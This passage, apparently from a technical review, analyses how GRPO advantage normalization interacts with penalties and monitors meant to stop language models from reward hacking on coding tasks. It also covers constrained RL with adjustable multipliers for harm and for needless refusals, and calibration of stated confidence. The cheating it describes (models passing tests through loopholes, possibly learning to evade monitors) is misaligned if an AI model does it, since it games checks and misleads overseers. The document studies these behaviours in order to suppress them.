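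The failure reward also made it less effective to check only groups with few passes. It removed the reinforcement for cheats in the checked groups, but cheats in the other groups still earned full reward. As cheating spread, the share of cheats that were in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the check would miss those cheats. The reflected penalty suppressed cheating within about ten steps, before it could spread that far.

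It makes sense to check the groups with the fewest passes first, because cheats gain most there. In a group of 16, a lone pass has an advantage of +3.75, while each of eight passes has +0.97 and each of 15 has +0.25. A single check can reverse the lone pass's advantage. Passes in such groups are also more likely to be cheats, since few honest attempts succeed. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of checks on these groups found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on randomly chosen groups.

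Li and colleagues tested this ordering over three seeds by checking a third of all passing responses with the reflected penalty. Late cheating was 0.16% or less when they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, 36.33% to 51.68% when they picked groups at random, and 45.62% to 55.78% when they picked individual responses at random. The average-reward calculation predicts that random checks would fail at this rate, since a third is less than half. The targeted version also needed about half as many checks, because passes became rarer as cheating stopped.

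The difference in cheating carried over to new problems. Models trained with random group checks cheated on 49% to 62% of held-out responses, while models trained with targeted checks cheated on at most 0.3%. Accuracy on those problems did not detectably differ between the two groups, so the random checks had not visibly reduced the models' ability to solve problems.

### Penalizing rare catches more heavily

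When a check covers only some cases, statisticians' standard remedy is to divide each correction by the probability of checking. Li and colleagues tried this on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered in code. A pass earned 1.2 and a well-formed failure 0.2, so the reflected penalty lowered a caught cheat's reward by 2, to −0.8. Each pass had a 28% chance of being checked, so weighting increased the reduction to 2/0.28, or about 7.14, and lowered a caught cheat's reward to about −5.94.

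If advantages are computed by subtracting only the group mean, enlarging the penalty to make up for unchecked samples gives, on average, the same update as checking everything. Dividing by the group's standard deviation s breaks that equality, because it limits how negative a caught cheat's advantage can become, however large the penalty. For example, if a group of eight contains four cheats and four honest failures, and the check catches one cheat, the caught cheat gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught cheats get +0.59 each and the honest failures get +0.17 each.

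The overall push toward cheating is the sum of the advantages of all the cheats in a group, divided by K. For this group, it is +0.468 with no checks and −0.468 when every response is checked. The weighted correction should also average −0.468, but it actually averages +0.016. As the probability of checking falls, the average moves closer to +0.468, because catches become rarer and the limit prevents each one from counting for more.

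The same thing happened in training, where the weighted correction left late cheating at 19.06% with the division and 0.82% without it, in one run each. Even without the division, models trained with the weighted correction solved a smaller share of held-out puzzles over three seeds, 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points below models trained with a similar number of targeted checks. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to noise in the updates, though they did not identify which part of the noise causes them.

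On the LeetCode problems, the researchers also tested a larger fixed penalty. When the reliable check covered only 10% of passing responses, targeted checks with the reflected penalty failed, and cheating late in training was 40.2% and 45.0% in two seeds. The researchers lowered the reward for a caught cheat from −2.5 to −11.5. Cheating fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, but rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40 and reached 44.9% within ten steps of continued training. This is understandable because the two rewards produce identical advantages in any checked group where every pass is a cheat and every failure receives the same reward.

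A larger penalty can help when checks are scattered across individual responses instead of covering whole groups. With 40% of passing responses checked and a reward of −11.5 for caught cheats, late cheating was 32 to 39 percentage points lower with scattered checks than with whole-group checks. A heavily penalized response inflates the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which shrinks the positive advantages of both uncaught cheats and honest solutions in that group. One of the two runs with scattered checks still ended with 13.7% cheating.

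Li and colleagues also used the cheats' summed advantage, calculated on about 1,000 prompts at the start of a run, to predict the rate of cheating late in the run. They predicted a rate below 2% if the sum was negative and at least 10% if it was positive. They were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded in advance. Four of the six misses involved the reward of −11.5, so the analysis is least reliable for the heavy penalties it was meant to explain. Two of those four runs checked whole groups at the 40% rate. Both started with a sum just below zero, but neither suppressed cheating.

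The size of the measure is also a poor guide. A rule that chose checks to make the measure more negative left late cheating at 47.81%, compared with 31.25% for the simpler targeted checks. The researchers did not compare their predictions with a simple baseline.

All of these runs used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and lasted 40 steps, starting after cheating had emerged. They do not show whether cheating would return in longer training. The reliable check was also assumed to make no mistakes, which is a strong assumption for most safety monitors.

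### Penalty weight, graded penalties and dropped responses

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study monitors that make mistakes. They built the LeetCode environment described above and trained Qwen3-4B in it for 400 steps, with ten seeds for each design. Their monitors scored every response, and the researchers varied what happened to the reward.

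The penalties tested were half, one and two times the correctness reward of 3, so a caught cheat earned 2, 0.5 or −2.5. The first value is above the failure reward, the second equals it, and the third equals the reflected penalty. The lightest penalties did not reduce cheating, and stronger ones suppressed it more effectively. Across designs, the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards early in training had a correlation of −0.65 with cheating.

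A monitor's errors weaken the deterrent at the middle setting. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, a cheat earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25, assuming that the model solves 35% of the problems and that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. But on a problem the model cannot solve, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, so cheating still earns more on average. At double weight, a cheat earns −1.9 on average, which is less than an honest attempt earns in either case.

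The researchers also compared two ways to turn the monitor's score into a penalty. A threshold penalty subtracts the full amount once the score passes a cutoff, while a graded penalty is proportional to the score. Graded penalties gave a stronger signal and reduced cheating more, but when their weight was doubled, 40% of the runs degenerated, meaning the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. Only 12 of the study's 670 training runs degenerated, so the problem was concentrated in a few designs.

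A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every response, including honest ones. At double weight, the penalty is six times the monitor's score. A correct answer with a monitor score of 0.6 would earn 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1, while a useless program that compiles and has a monitor score of 0.05 would earn 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. GRPO reinforces whichever response does best in its group, so a few such comparisons can teach the model to give up on the task. Training against a monitor with a strong penalty also risks teaching the model to defeat the monitor.

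Dropping flagged responses is the mildest option. A dropped response does not count towards the group's mean or standard deviation and gets no advantage, although the KL penalty still applies to it. This avoids saturation, and a false alarm wastes an honest response without discouraging it. But cheating still emerged in four of ten seeds, even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every cheating response.

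They trace this to responses that used the loophole but did not count as cheats because they also solved the problem. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and a group contains three cheats, one correct answer that also uses the loophole, and four honest failures. If the cheats are removed from the group, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.79, so training reinforces the loophole. If the cheats stay and receive the reflected penalty, they each get an advantage of −1.06 and the correct answer gets +1.77, so three responses discourage the loophole while one still reinforces it.

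Like the failure reward, dropping flagged responses removes the incentive to cheat in those responses but doesn't replace it with another incentive. It also leaves fewer responses to compare. If the monitor flags most of a group, the remaining responses are more likely to have equal rewards and produce no update.

### Before or after normalization

All of these penalties enter the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. A designer could avoid saturation by normalizing the task reward first and then applying the penalty to the advantage.

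Normalization can only undo a penalty applied before it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gets this backwards, arguing that the penalty has to be applied before normalization so that "normalization does not undo the intended discounting". Wu and Tang did not train a model with the penalty applied afterwards, so their experiments cannot settle the question.

Their results are better evidence about the size of the penalty. They trained small models on LeetCode problems with permission to rewrite the tests, and calculated from each model's internal activations how strongly a response was associated with taking shortcuts. Let z be this score, standardized within the group. For responses with a positive z, the additive version subtracted αz from the reward r, and the multiplicative version replaced r with

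r · (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. They set α to 2 in both versions.

| Model | Cheating, no penalty | Additive penalty | Multiplicative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% | 16.0% |

Wu and Tang argue that the multiplicative penalty works better because it concentrates on responses that earn high rewards. A simpler explanation is that only this version made most cheats earn less than an honest failure. A passing cheat earned 3.5 before the penalty, and a failed program that compiled earned 0.5. For a cheat with z = 1, the additive penalty leaves a reward of 1.5, while the multiplicative one leaves −1.62. With α = 1, the multiplicative penalty would leave 0.94, still more than an honest failure earns,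 and Phi-4-mini cheated 84.0% of the time at that setting. Raising α above 2 helped little more.

Two studies apply an adjustment after normalization, though neither concerns safety. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives each prompt its own multiplier and notes that, when there are only two reward values, normalization cancels a multiplier applied before it. A multiplier applied afterwards scales the prompt's contribution to the update by exactly that factor. *ExTra* (2026) adds a bonus for unusual correct solutions to mathematics problems after normalization, so that the bonus cannot change the mean or standard deviation of the task reward. It does not compare training with the bonus added before and after normalization.

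Subtracting a fixed penalty from the advantage has its own weakness. The table compares subtracting a penalty of 2 from the reward with subtracting it from the advantage, for groups of eight in which a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

| Group | Response | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caught cheat passes, seven honest failures | Cheat | −2.47 | +0.47 |
| | Failures | +0.35 | −0.35 |
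| Four pass, one of them a caught cheat | Cheat | −1.77 | −1.06 |
| | Other passes | +1.06 | +0.94 |
| | Failures | −0.35 | −0.94 |
| All pass, one of them a caught cheat | Cheat | −2.47 | −2.00 |
| | Other passes | +0.35 | 0 |
| All pass by cheating, all caught | Cheats | 0 | −2.00 |

If the penalty is applied afterwards, it no longer helps honest failures or weakens the task signal. It can also discourage cheating in a group where every response cheats. But it is too weak on the hard problem in the first group, where cheating is rewarded most. To guarantee a negative advantage for every caught cheat, the penalty would have to exceed the saturation limit. Too large a term also does damage when applied at this stage. In *ExTra*, raising the weight of the bonus from 1 to 5 cut average accuracy from 52.0% to 41.6%, below the 48.0% reached without the bonus.

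Li and colleagues avoid the first problem by scaling the correction to what the cheating response had gained. They compute a checked group's normalized advantages twice, with the original rewards and with the reflected penalty, and multiply the difference by a constant. The advantage of the lone cheating response in the first group goes from +2.475 to −2.475, so it gets the largest correction. With checks on only 10% of passing responses and a constant of 3.1, late cheating was 0.04%. With the same share checked, but the reward lowered to −11.5 before normalization, it was 7.9% and rising. There was only one run of each, but this is the closest available comparison of how correcting before and after normalization affects cheating, and it favours applying the stronger correction after normalization.

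That result depends on the check making no mistakes. Suppose a monitor wrongly flagged the lone pass in the first group, and it was an honest solution. No penalty applied before normalization could push the solution's advantage below −2.475, but the correction with a constant of 3.1 would push it to −12.9.

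## Safety as a constraint with an adjustable price

A designer who fixes a penalty in advance has to guess its size, and the right size changes as the model learns. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on how often the model may break a rule, and training adjusts the penalty until the model stays within that limit.

### A limit instead of a weight

Let J be the average task reward a model earns and V the share of its responses that break a rule. The constrained problem is

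maximize J subject to V ≤ d

where d is the permitted rate, for example 1%. The standard method trains the model on the task reward minus a multiplier, λ, for each violation. After each batch, it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(V̂ − d) )

Here V̂ is the violation rate in the batch and η is a step size. With a limit of 1% and η = 0.5, a batch in which 5% of responses break the rule raises the penalty for a violation by 0.02. When the violation rate is below the limit, the penalty falls, to a minimum of zero.

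In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) show how hard it is to find fixed weights by trial and error. They trained a navigation agent under one, two or three rules and tried seven penalty weights for each rule. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and still performed well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. They recommend scoring each violation as 1 and anything else as 0, so that the limit can be read as a rate. They also rescale the multipliers and the weight on the task reward to add up to 1, which prevents a constraint that stays violated from causing huge updates.

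In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models, using PPO. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the first set of rankings and a cost model on the second, and used a multiplier to balance the two. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier doesn't account for the whole drop, because each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

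In a GPT-4-judged comparison of the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than the multiplier did.

*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost of answers, not the rate of violations. Its cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so many very harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

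*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images as input, divides both the reward term and the cost term by 1 + λ so that updates don't grow with the multiplier λ. This denominator is the same for every prompt, unlike GRPO's standard deviation, so a cost always has λ times the weight of a reward.

### A multiplier inside the sum

Under summed normalization, the multiplier affects the total reward and also the standard deviation that divides it. Girgis and colleagues worked out the consequences. For one group, let S be the task reward minus each violation cost cⱼ times its multiplier λⱼ, and let s be the standard deviation of S. Let N_t be the update that the task reward would produce without division by a standard deviation, and Nⱼ the corresponding update for cost j. The group's update is then

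g = D / s, where D = N_t − Σ λⱼNⱼ

Raising the multiplier on constraint j changes this update at the rate

∂g/∂λⱼ = −Nⱼ/s + (D/s³) · Cov(S, cⱼ)

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against violations of rule j. The second term rescales D, which contains the task reward and every other constraint. Once the price is high, responses that break rule j have low total rewards, so the covariance is negative and raising the price again weakens everything in D.

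Their Theorem 4.1 covers multipliers that share a fixed total with the weight on the task reward, as Roy and colleagues recommend. Each constraint has an adjustable parameter zⱼ, and its multiplier is the exponential of zⱼ divided by the sum of all such exponentials. The theorem gives the sensitivity as

∂g/∂zⱼ = λⱼ · ( ∂g/∂λⱼ − Σ λₘ · ∂g/∂λₘ )

where the sum includes the weight on the task reward. Girgis and colleagues describe the competition for a fixed total as another way in which one multiplier affects the others. Under summed normalization, however, the sum in this formula is always zero. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves g unchanged, because the factor cancels when the total is divided by s. The shared denominator therefore accounts for all of the unintended effect.

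They also write that the denominator changes the direction of the update. As with fixed weights, this happens only when training sums over groups with different values of s, because within one group g always points in the same direction as D.

For an extreme case, suppose eight responses cover every combination of correct or wrong, breaking rule A or not, and breaking rule B or not. The three scores are then uncorrelated and vary equally. With a weight of 1 on the task reward and a multiplier of 1 on rule B, the effective weights are:

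| Multiplier on rule A | Rule A | Task reward | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Raising the multiplier from 10 to 100 barely strengthens the training signal for rule A, for the same reason that a large fixed penalty saturates, but it removes 90% of the remaining weight on the task and rule B. Even so, the multiplier keeps rising as long as the model keeps breaking rule A. In a group where only rule A varies, even a tiny multiplier has its full effect.

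### What the multiplier means as a price

Constrained GRPO, the method that Girgis and colleagues propose, normalizes the task reward and each cost separately and then applies the multipliers:

A = λ_t · z_t − Σ λⱼ · zⱼ

In the example above, the weight on rule A would equal its multiplier, while the weights on the task reward and rule B would stay at 1. If the multipliers share a fixed total, raising one still lowers the others, but by the same proportion in every group. The paper acknowledges that the method does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective.

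In the original problem, the multiplier at the optimum is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the designer loosens the limit. With a multiplier of 3, raising the permitted violation rate from 1% to 2% would add about 0.03 to the average reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the multiplier in a simpler setting, where the language model is frozen and only the choice among its outputs changes. The constrained problem then reduces to finding a single number, the multiplier.

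With an adjustable multiplier, as with a fixed weight, separate normalization makes the penalty for a violation depend on how often the model commits one. Suppose half of the responses in large groups are correct. With a multiplier of 1, a violation offsets one correct answer when half of the responses break the rule, 1.7 correct answers when 10% do, and 5 when 1% do.

The limit d still applies to the actual violation rate, because the multiplier update compares d with the unnormalized rate. If training settles with the multiplier above zero, the average violation rate in training equals d under either form of normalization. Separate normalization loses the guarantee that the model earns the highest reward possible within that limit.

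No multiplier can fix variance collapse, because a safety penalty shared by every response in a group cancels when the group mean is subtracted. Suppose a model always breaks a rule on 5% of prompts and never on the others, and the limit is 1%. The multiplier rises after every batch but doesn't affect the update. If a few other prompts later produce groups in which only some responses break the rule, the inflated multiplier applies to those groups.

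A constraint that the model can't satisfy causes similar trouble. Girgis and colleagues warn that one such constraint can stall progress on the rest. When the weights add up to 1, the unsatisfied constraint's multiplier eventually takes up nearly all of the total.

### Lava, driving and arithmetic

For their first test, Girgis and colleagues reused the grid with lava and gave the agent a battery to keep charged. They limited both lava visits and low-battery steps to 1%. Under summed normalization, both rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Under separate normalization, the rates rose towards 1% and results varied less across five seeds.

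The summed version also ended with a worse policy in two variants of the experiment, one without the battery constraint and one with a looser battery limit. Staying below a limit is not a failure in itself, but here the agent gave up task success for caution that the designer had not asked for. The method used to make the weights sum to 1 probably contributed, because it keeps every multiplier above zero, and dividing by s can restore even a tiny multiplier to full strength.

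The driving test used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned four seconds of driving at a time. The task reward combined progress, comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. Three constraints required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. Stage 1 of NAVSIM uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones where the model must recover from a poor starting position. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

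| Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Tuned fixed weights, summed normalization | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned fixed weights, separate normalization | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraints, summed normalization | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, separate normalization | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constraints, PPO (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.737 | 0.536 |

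Training directly on the overall score made the model worse. That score is zero if the car breaks any hard rule, which include the three constraints and obeying traffic lights. A plan that fixes one of two violations therefore still scores zero, and if every plan in a group breaks a rule, the group produces no update.

Under summed normalization, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum. But compliance stayed below 99% in training, and progress along the route kept improving despite its very low weight. This probably happened because dividing by s restored the progress reward to nearly full strength in groups where every plan stayed on the road. Under separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress fell, which was the intended effect of the multipliers.

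PPO-Lagrangian, which combines multipliers with a critic, did best in stage 2. It also avoided at-fault collisions in more scenes than Constrained GRPO in both stages (98.6% against 95.7% in stage 1, and 89.5% against 85.3% in stage 2). It made less progress along the route and needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as its critic, but a designer mainly concerned with collisions would choose it based on these results. None of the trained models stayed on the drivable area in 99% of test scenes, and the highest rate was 92.8%, with separate normalization in stage 1.

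The third test, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, rewarded the model for short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, reversing the usual roles. The other two constraints were correct format and whole-number answers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model size | Constraints, summed | Constraints, separate | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.640 | 0.712 | 0.629 | 0.604 |
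| 3 billion | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.642 |
| 7 billion | 0.731 | 0.887 | 0.768 | 0.891 |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO, but its answers were longer (328 tokens against 257). GDPO averaged 127 tokens, but it had no minimum rate of correct answers to meet, so comparing against it mostly shows the benefit of setting a limit. Comparing summed and separate normalization is a better test of the theorem.

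Even that comparison is hard to interpret. Girgis and colleagues set the correctness threshold for the largest model at 95% and write that training met all the thresholds. If this includes the summed version, its accuracy fell from at least 95% in training to 73% on the test. The gap between the two versions would then reflect how well the behavior carried over to new problems, not how well the multiplier enforced the constraint.

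### Collisions in robot training

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same combination of separately normalized rewards and costs to a robot arm that follows written instructions among obstacles. To avoid real collisions during training, the robot practices inside a video model that predicts the results of its actions. One classifier estimates progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit on this cost is 0.2.

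In simulation, the robot completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method, SafeVLA, which also uses constraints. With obstacles in new positions, the figures were 49.62% and 49.50%. The two methods differ in more than how they combine reward and cost, and *SafeDojo* does not compare normalizing reward and cost separately with normalizing their sum.

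A smaller test on one task gives only weak support for adjusting the multiplier. Without the adjustment, collision-free success fell from 48% to 46%, while success regardless of collisions rose from 60% to 68%. The multiplier's starting value made a much larger difference to collision-free success, which was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

This is partly because training made only 20 to 100 updates, each of which could raise the multiplier by at most 0.04 or lower it by at most 0.01. The designer therefore still had to tune a weight, even though the multiplier was supposed to make that unnecessary.

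### Harmful requests and needless refusals

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) provides the most direct test on harmlessness. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on harmful and harmless requests, with a limit of 10% each on harmful help and on refusals of harmless requests. A second model scored each response by the probability that it gave harmful help or refused.

On a harmful request, the ordinary reward was 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. The multiplier subtracts a further λp, which makes the total

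1 − (1 + λ)p

Summed normalization cancels the factor 1 + λ, so the multiplier has no effect on these groups. The figures below are the share of 1,037 held-out adversarial requests for which the model gave harmful help, averaged over three seeds. The last column uses scores that Han corrected to match the rates found by a separate judge.

| Advantage | No limits | Limits, original scores | Limits, corrected scores |
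|---|---|---|---|
| Summed normalization | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Mean-only | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Separate normalization | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Under summed normalization, the multiplier for harm climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. The cancellation was only approximate in this run because the penalty used corrected scores and the ordinary reward did not. Separate normalization gave the lowest rate of harm but moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as mean-only advantages did. With corrected scores, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% with standard GRPO to 4.0% under both methods, still well within the limit.

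The correction mattered because the multiplier depends on the average score. The original scorer ranked responses well, but its average refusal probability on harmless requests was 18% when the true rate was 2%. Because the 18% estimate exceeded the 10% limit, the multiplier on refusals kept rising and training discouraged refusal, which made the limit on harmful help harder to meet.

Han gives a rule for such errors. If a scorer overstates a rate by b and the multiplier settles above zero, the true rate settles at d − b. Here that would be 10% − 16%, a negative rate, which is impossible, so the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches its cap or training ends. Understating a rate has the opposite effect. When Han cubed another scorer's probabilities, which preserves their order but makes violations look rarer, the multiplier for harm fell back to zero and harm rose from 7.5% to 12.2%.

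Han corrected the scores using a judge's labels on training responses, and the same judge later graded the models, which could favor the corrected runs. When the labels came from a different model, harm was 6.6% with mean-only advantages, close to the original 6.1%, so the choice of judge explains little of the improvement.

Another of Han's experiments tests whether the multiplier works as a price. In one run with mean-only advantages, the multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42, with 7.6% harm. Fixing it at 2 from the start gave 8.1% harm, but fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as with no limits. If the final value were the right weight for violations, fixing the multiplier there should have given about 7.6%. Normalization can't explain the gap, because these runs did not divide by a standard deviation. However, they lasted only 80 steps, and a multiplier that is still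 changing depends on the course of training as well as on how much a violation should count. The comparison is also noisy. In one of three seeds, the limits lowered harm only from 10.0% to 9.8%.

*CARGO-VL* (2026), which trains vision-language models to handle conflicts between text and images, also found that adjusting the multipliers matters. It reports that freezing them brought back one-sided answers or excessive deferral.

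Even when the multiplier works as intended, the trained agent may not be safe enough. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a medical agent with Constrained GRPO on cases from general practice. The errors it was penalized for included treating a patient who needed a specialist and referring one who did not. Constrained GRPO improved on unconstrained training, but safety failures remained far too common for clinical use. Reducing one of these errors can also increase the other, because an agent can avoid every missed referral by referring everyone. If the agent can't tell the patients apart well enough to meet both limits, raising the multipliers won't give it the medical judgment it lacks.

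## Why rewards for honest confidence can produce overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters for safety because people use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that overconfident models can mislead users in healthcare, law and finance.

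A reward for correctness alone does not encourage a model to express doubt, because a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model was certain or guessing. When Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with such a reward, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Adding a reward for honest confidence should help, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make that reward favor exaggerated confidence.

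### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. Let q be the stated probability of an event, and let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common rules are

logarithmic score: a · ln q + (1 − a) · ln(1 − q)

Brier score: −(a − q)²

If an event has a true probability of 80%, stating 80% gives an average Brier score of −0.160, while stating 99% gives −0.196. The average logarithmic scores for the same two statements are −0.50 and −0.93.

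Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. For the same event, the absolute-error score, −|a − q|, averages −0.8 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1, so the best strategy is to claim 100%.

### How the division moves the target

Suppose a prompt asks for the probability of an event. Every response in the group forecasts the same event, so they all face the same outcome. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's scores if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. GRPO divides by σ₁ in the first case and by σ₀ in the second. Averaged over both outcomes, the update therefore gives them weights of p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀, where p is the true probability, instead of p and 1 − p. The stated probability that training now favours is

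p* = (p/σ₁) / ( p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀ )

If the responses cluster tightly around a probability c, each standard deviation is roughly the spread of the stated probabilities times the slope of the score at c. For the logarithmic score, the slopes have sizes 1/c if the event happens and 1/(1 − c) if it doesn't. For the Brier score they are 2(1 − c) and 2c. In both cases σ₀/σ₁ = c/(1 − c), so

p*/(1 − p*) = p/(1 − p) · c/(1 − c)

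If the true probability is 80% and responses state confidence near 80%, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the target moves to 16/17, or about 94%. Other smooth proper scores give the same result because they all have the same ratio between the score's slopes for correct and incorrect answers. At any confidence c, honesty is optimal only if those slopes balance when weighted by c and 1 − c, which fixes their ratio.

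The table shows a group of four responses and their Brier scores. The last two columns show the average advantages when the event has an 80% chance of happening.

| Stated probability | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average, GRPO | Average, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | −1.12 | +1.09 | −0.67 | −0.00015 |
| 79% | −0.53 | +0.55 | −0.31 | +0.00015 |
| 81% | +0.57 | −0.54 | +0.35 | +0.00015 |
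| 82% | +1.07 | −1.10 | +0.64 | −0.00015 |

Advantages that only subtract the group mean slightly favour the two forecasts closest to 80%, while GRPO strongly favours the highest forecast. The raw Brier scores differ four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, which compensates for that outcome being rarer. GRPO removes this compensation when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

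In a tight group, the division leaves little more than the order of the forecasts. Higher forecasts gain when the event happens and lose by about the same amount when it doesn't. Since it happens 80% of the time, they gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for each standard deviation above the group's average forecast. In effect, GRPO has replaced the proper score with the absolute error, so this push doesn't depend on c and doesn't stop at 94%. Once the responses cluster there, the target is above 98%.

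When the true probability is 50% and the responses are centred on 50%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no distortion. But if the responses cluster around 70% instead, the formula gives a target of 70%, so training doesn't move them back towards 50%.

### Forecasts that end at 1% or 99%

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered this effect and tested it on two tasks, using the logarithmic score as the reward. The first task had 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model learned to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly change a pattern of gene activity in cells. The answers came from real experiments, and the test used genes whose perturbations were not in the training data.

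The study measured expected calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened in each bin.

| Training | Artificial questions, calibration error | Artificial questions, accuracy | Gene experiments, calibration error | Gene experiments, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
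| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO drove the forecasts to 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and to 1% for every category below. This accounts for the whole calibration error, because the model assigned 99% probability to the more likely answer but was right only 75.1% of the time, a gap of 0.239. Accuracy stayed the same because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem.

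Bereket and Leskovec explain the bias with the same two standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₀. They calculated the advantages for an event with a true probability of 70%. When the stated probabilities were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, dividing by the standard deviation caused little bias, because σ₁ and σ₀ are then equal. As the forecasts gathered near the true value, GRPO began to give overconfident forecasts advantages that were too high, and the bias grew as the forecasts became more extreme. The bias can therefore appear late in training, after the model has learned roughly the right probability.

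On the gene task, the researchers evaluated the other three methods at the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same step, although its validation reward had started falling much earlier, so stopping GRPO early might have given a smaller error. The artificial task gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't depend on this choice. Changing how the update clips probability ratios made almost no difference there, which leaves the division as the cause.

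### More than two outcomes

Many forecasts involve several possible outcomes, and there the error need not be overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general result for large groups. If outcome k has true probability pₖ, and the scores have standard deviation σₖ when it occurs, the division makes the target proportional to

pₖ / (σₖ + ε)

where ε is the small constant in the denominator. The true probabilities remain the target only if σₖ is the same for every outcome. If the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, the target becomes more extreme than the truth. Otherwise it can become flatter or shift probability from one outcome to another.

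For example, suppose outcome A has a probability of 40%, and B and C have 30% each. The responses are all close to these values and differ only in how much probability they shift to A equally from B and C. With the Brier score, the standard deviations of the reward when A, B and C occur are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so the target becomes about 31% for A and 35% each for B and C. Although A is the most likely outcome, it fails to occur 60% of the time, so responses that give it more probability get a negative advantage on average.

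Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. They trained it to search a news archive and forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market, then tested it on 230 later events. The losses below range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

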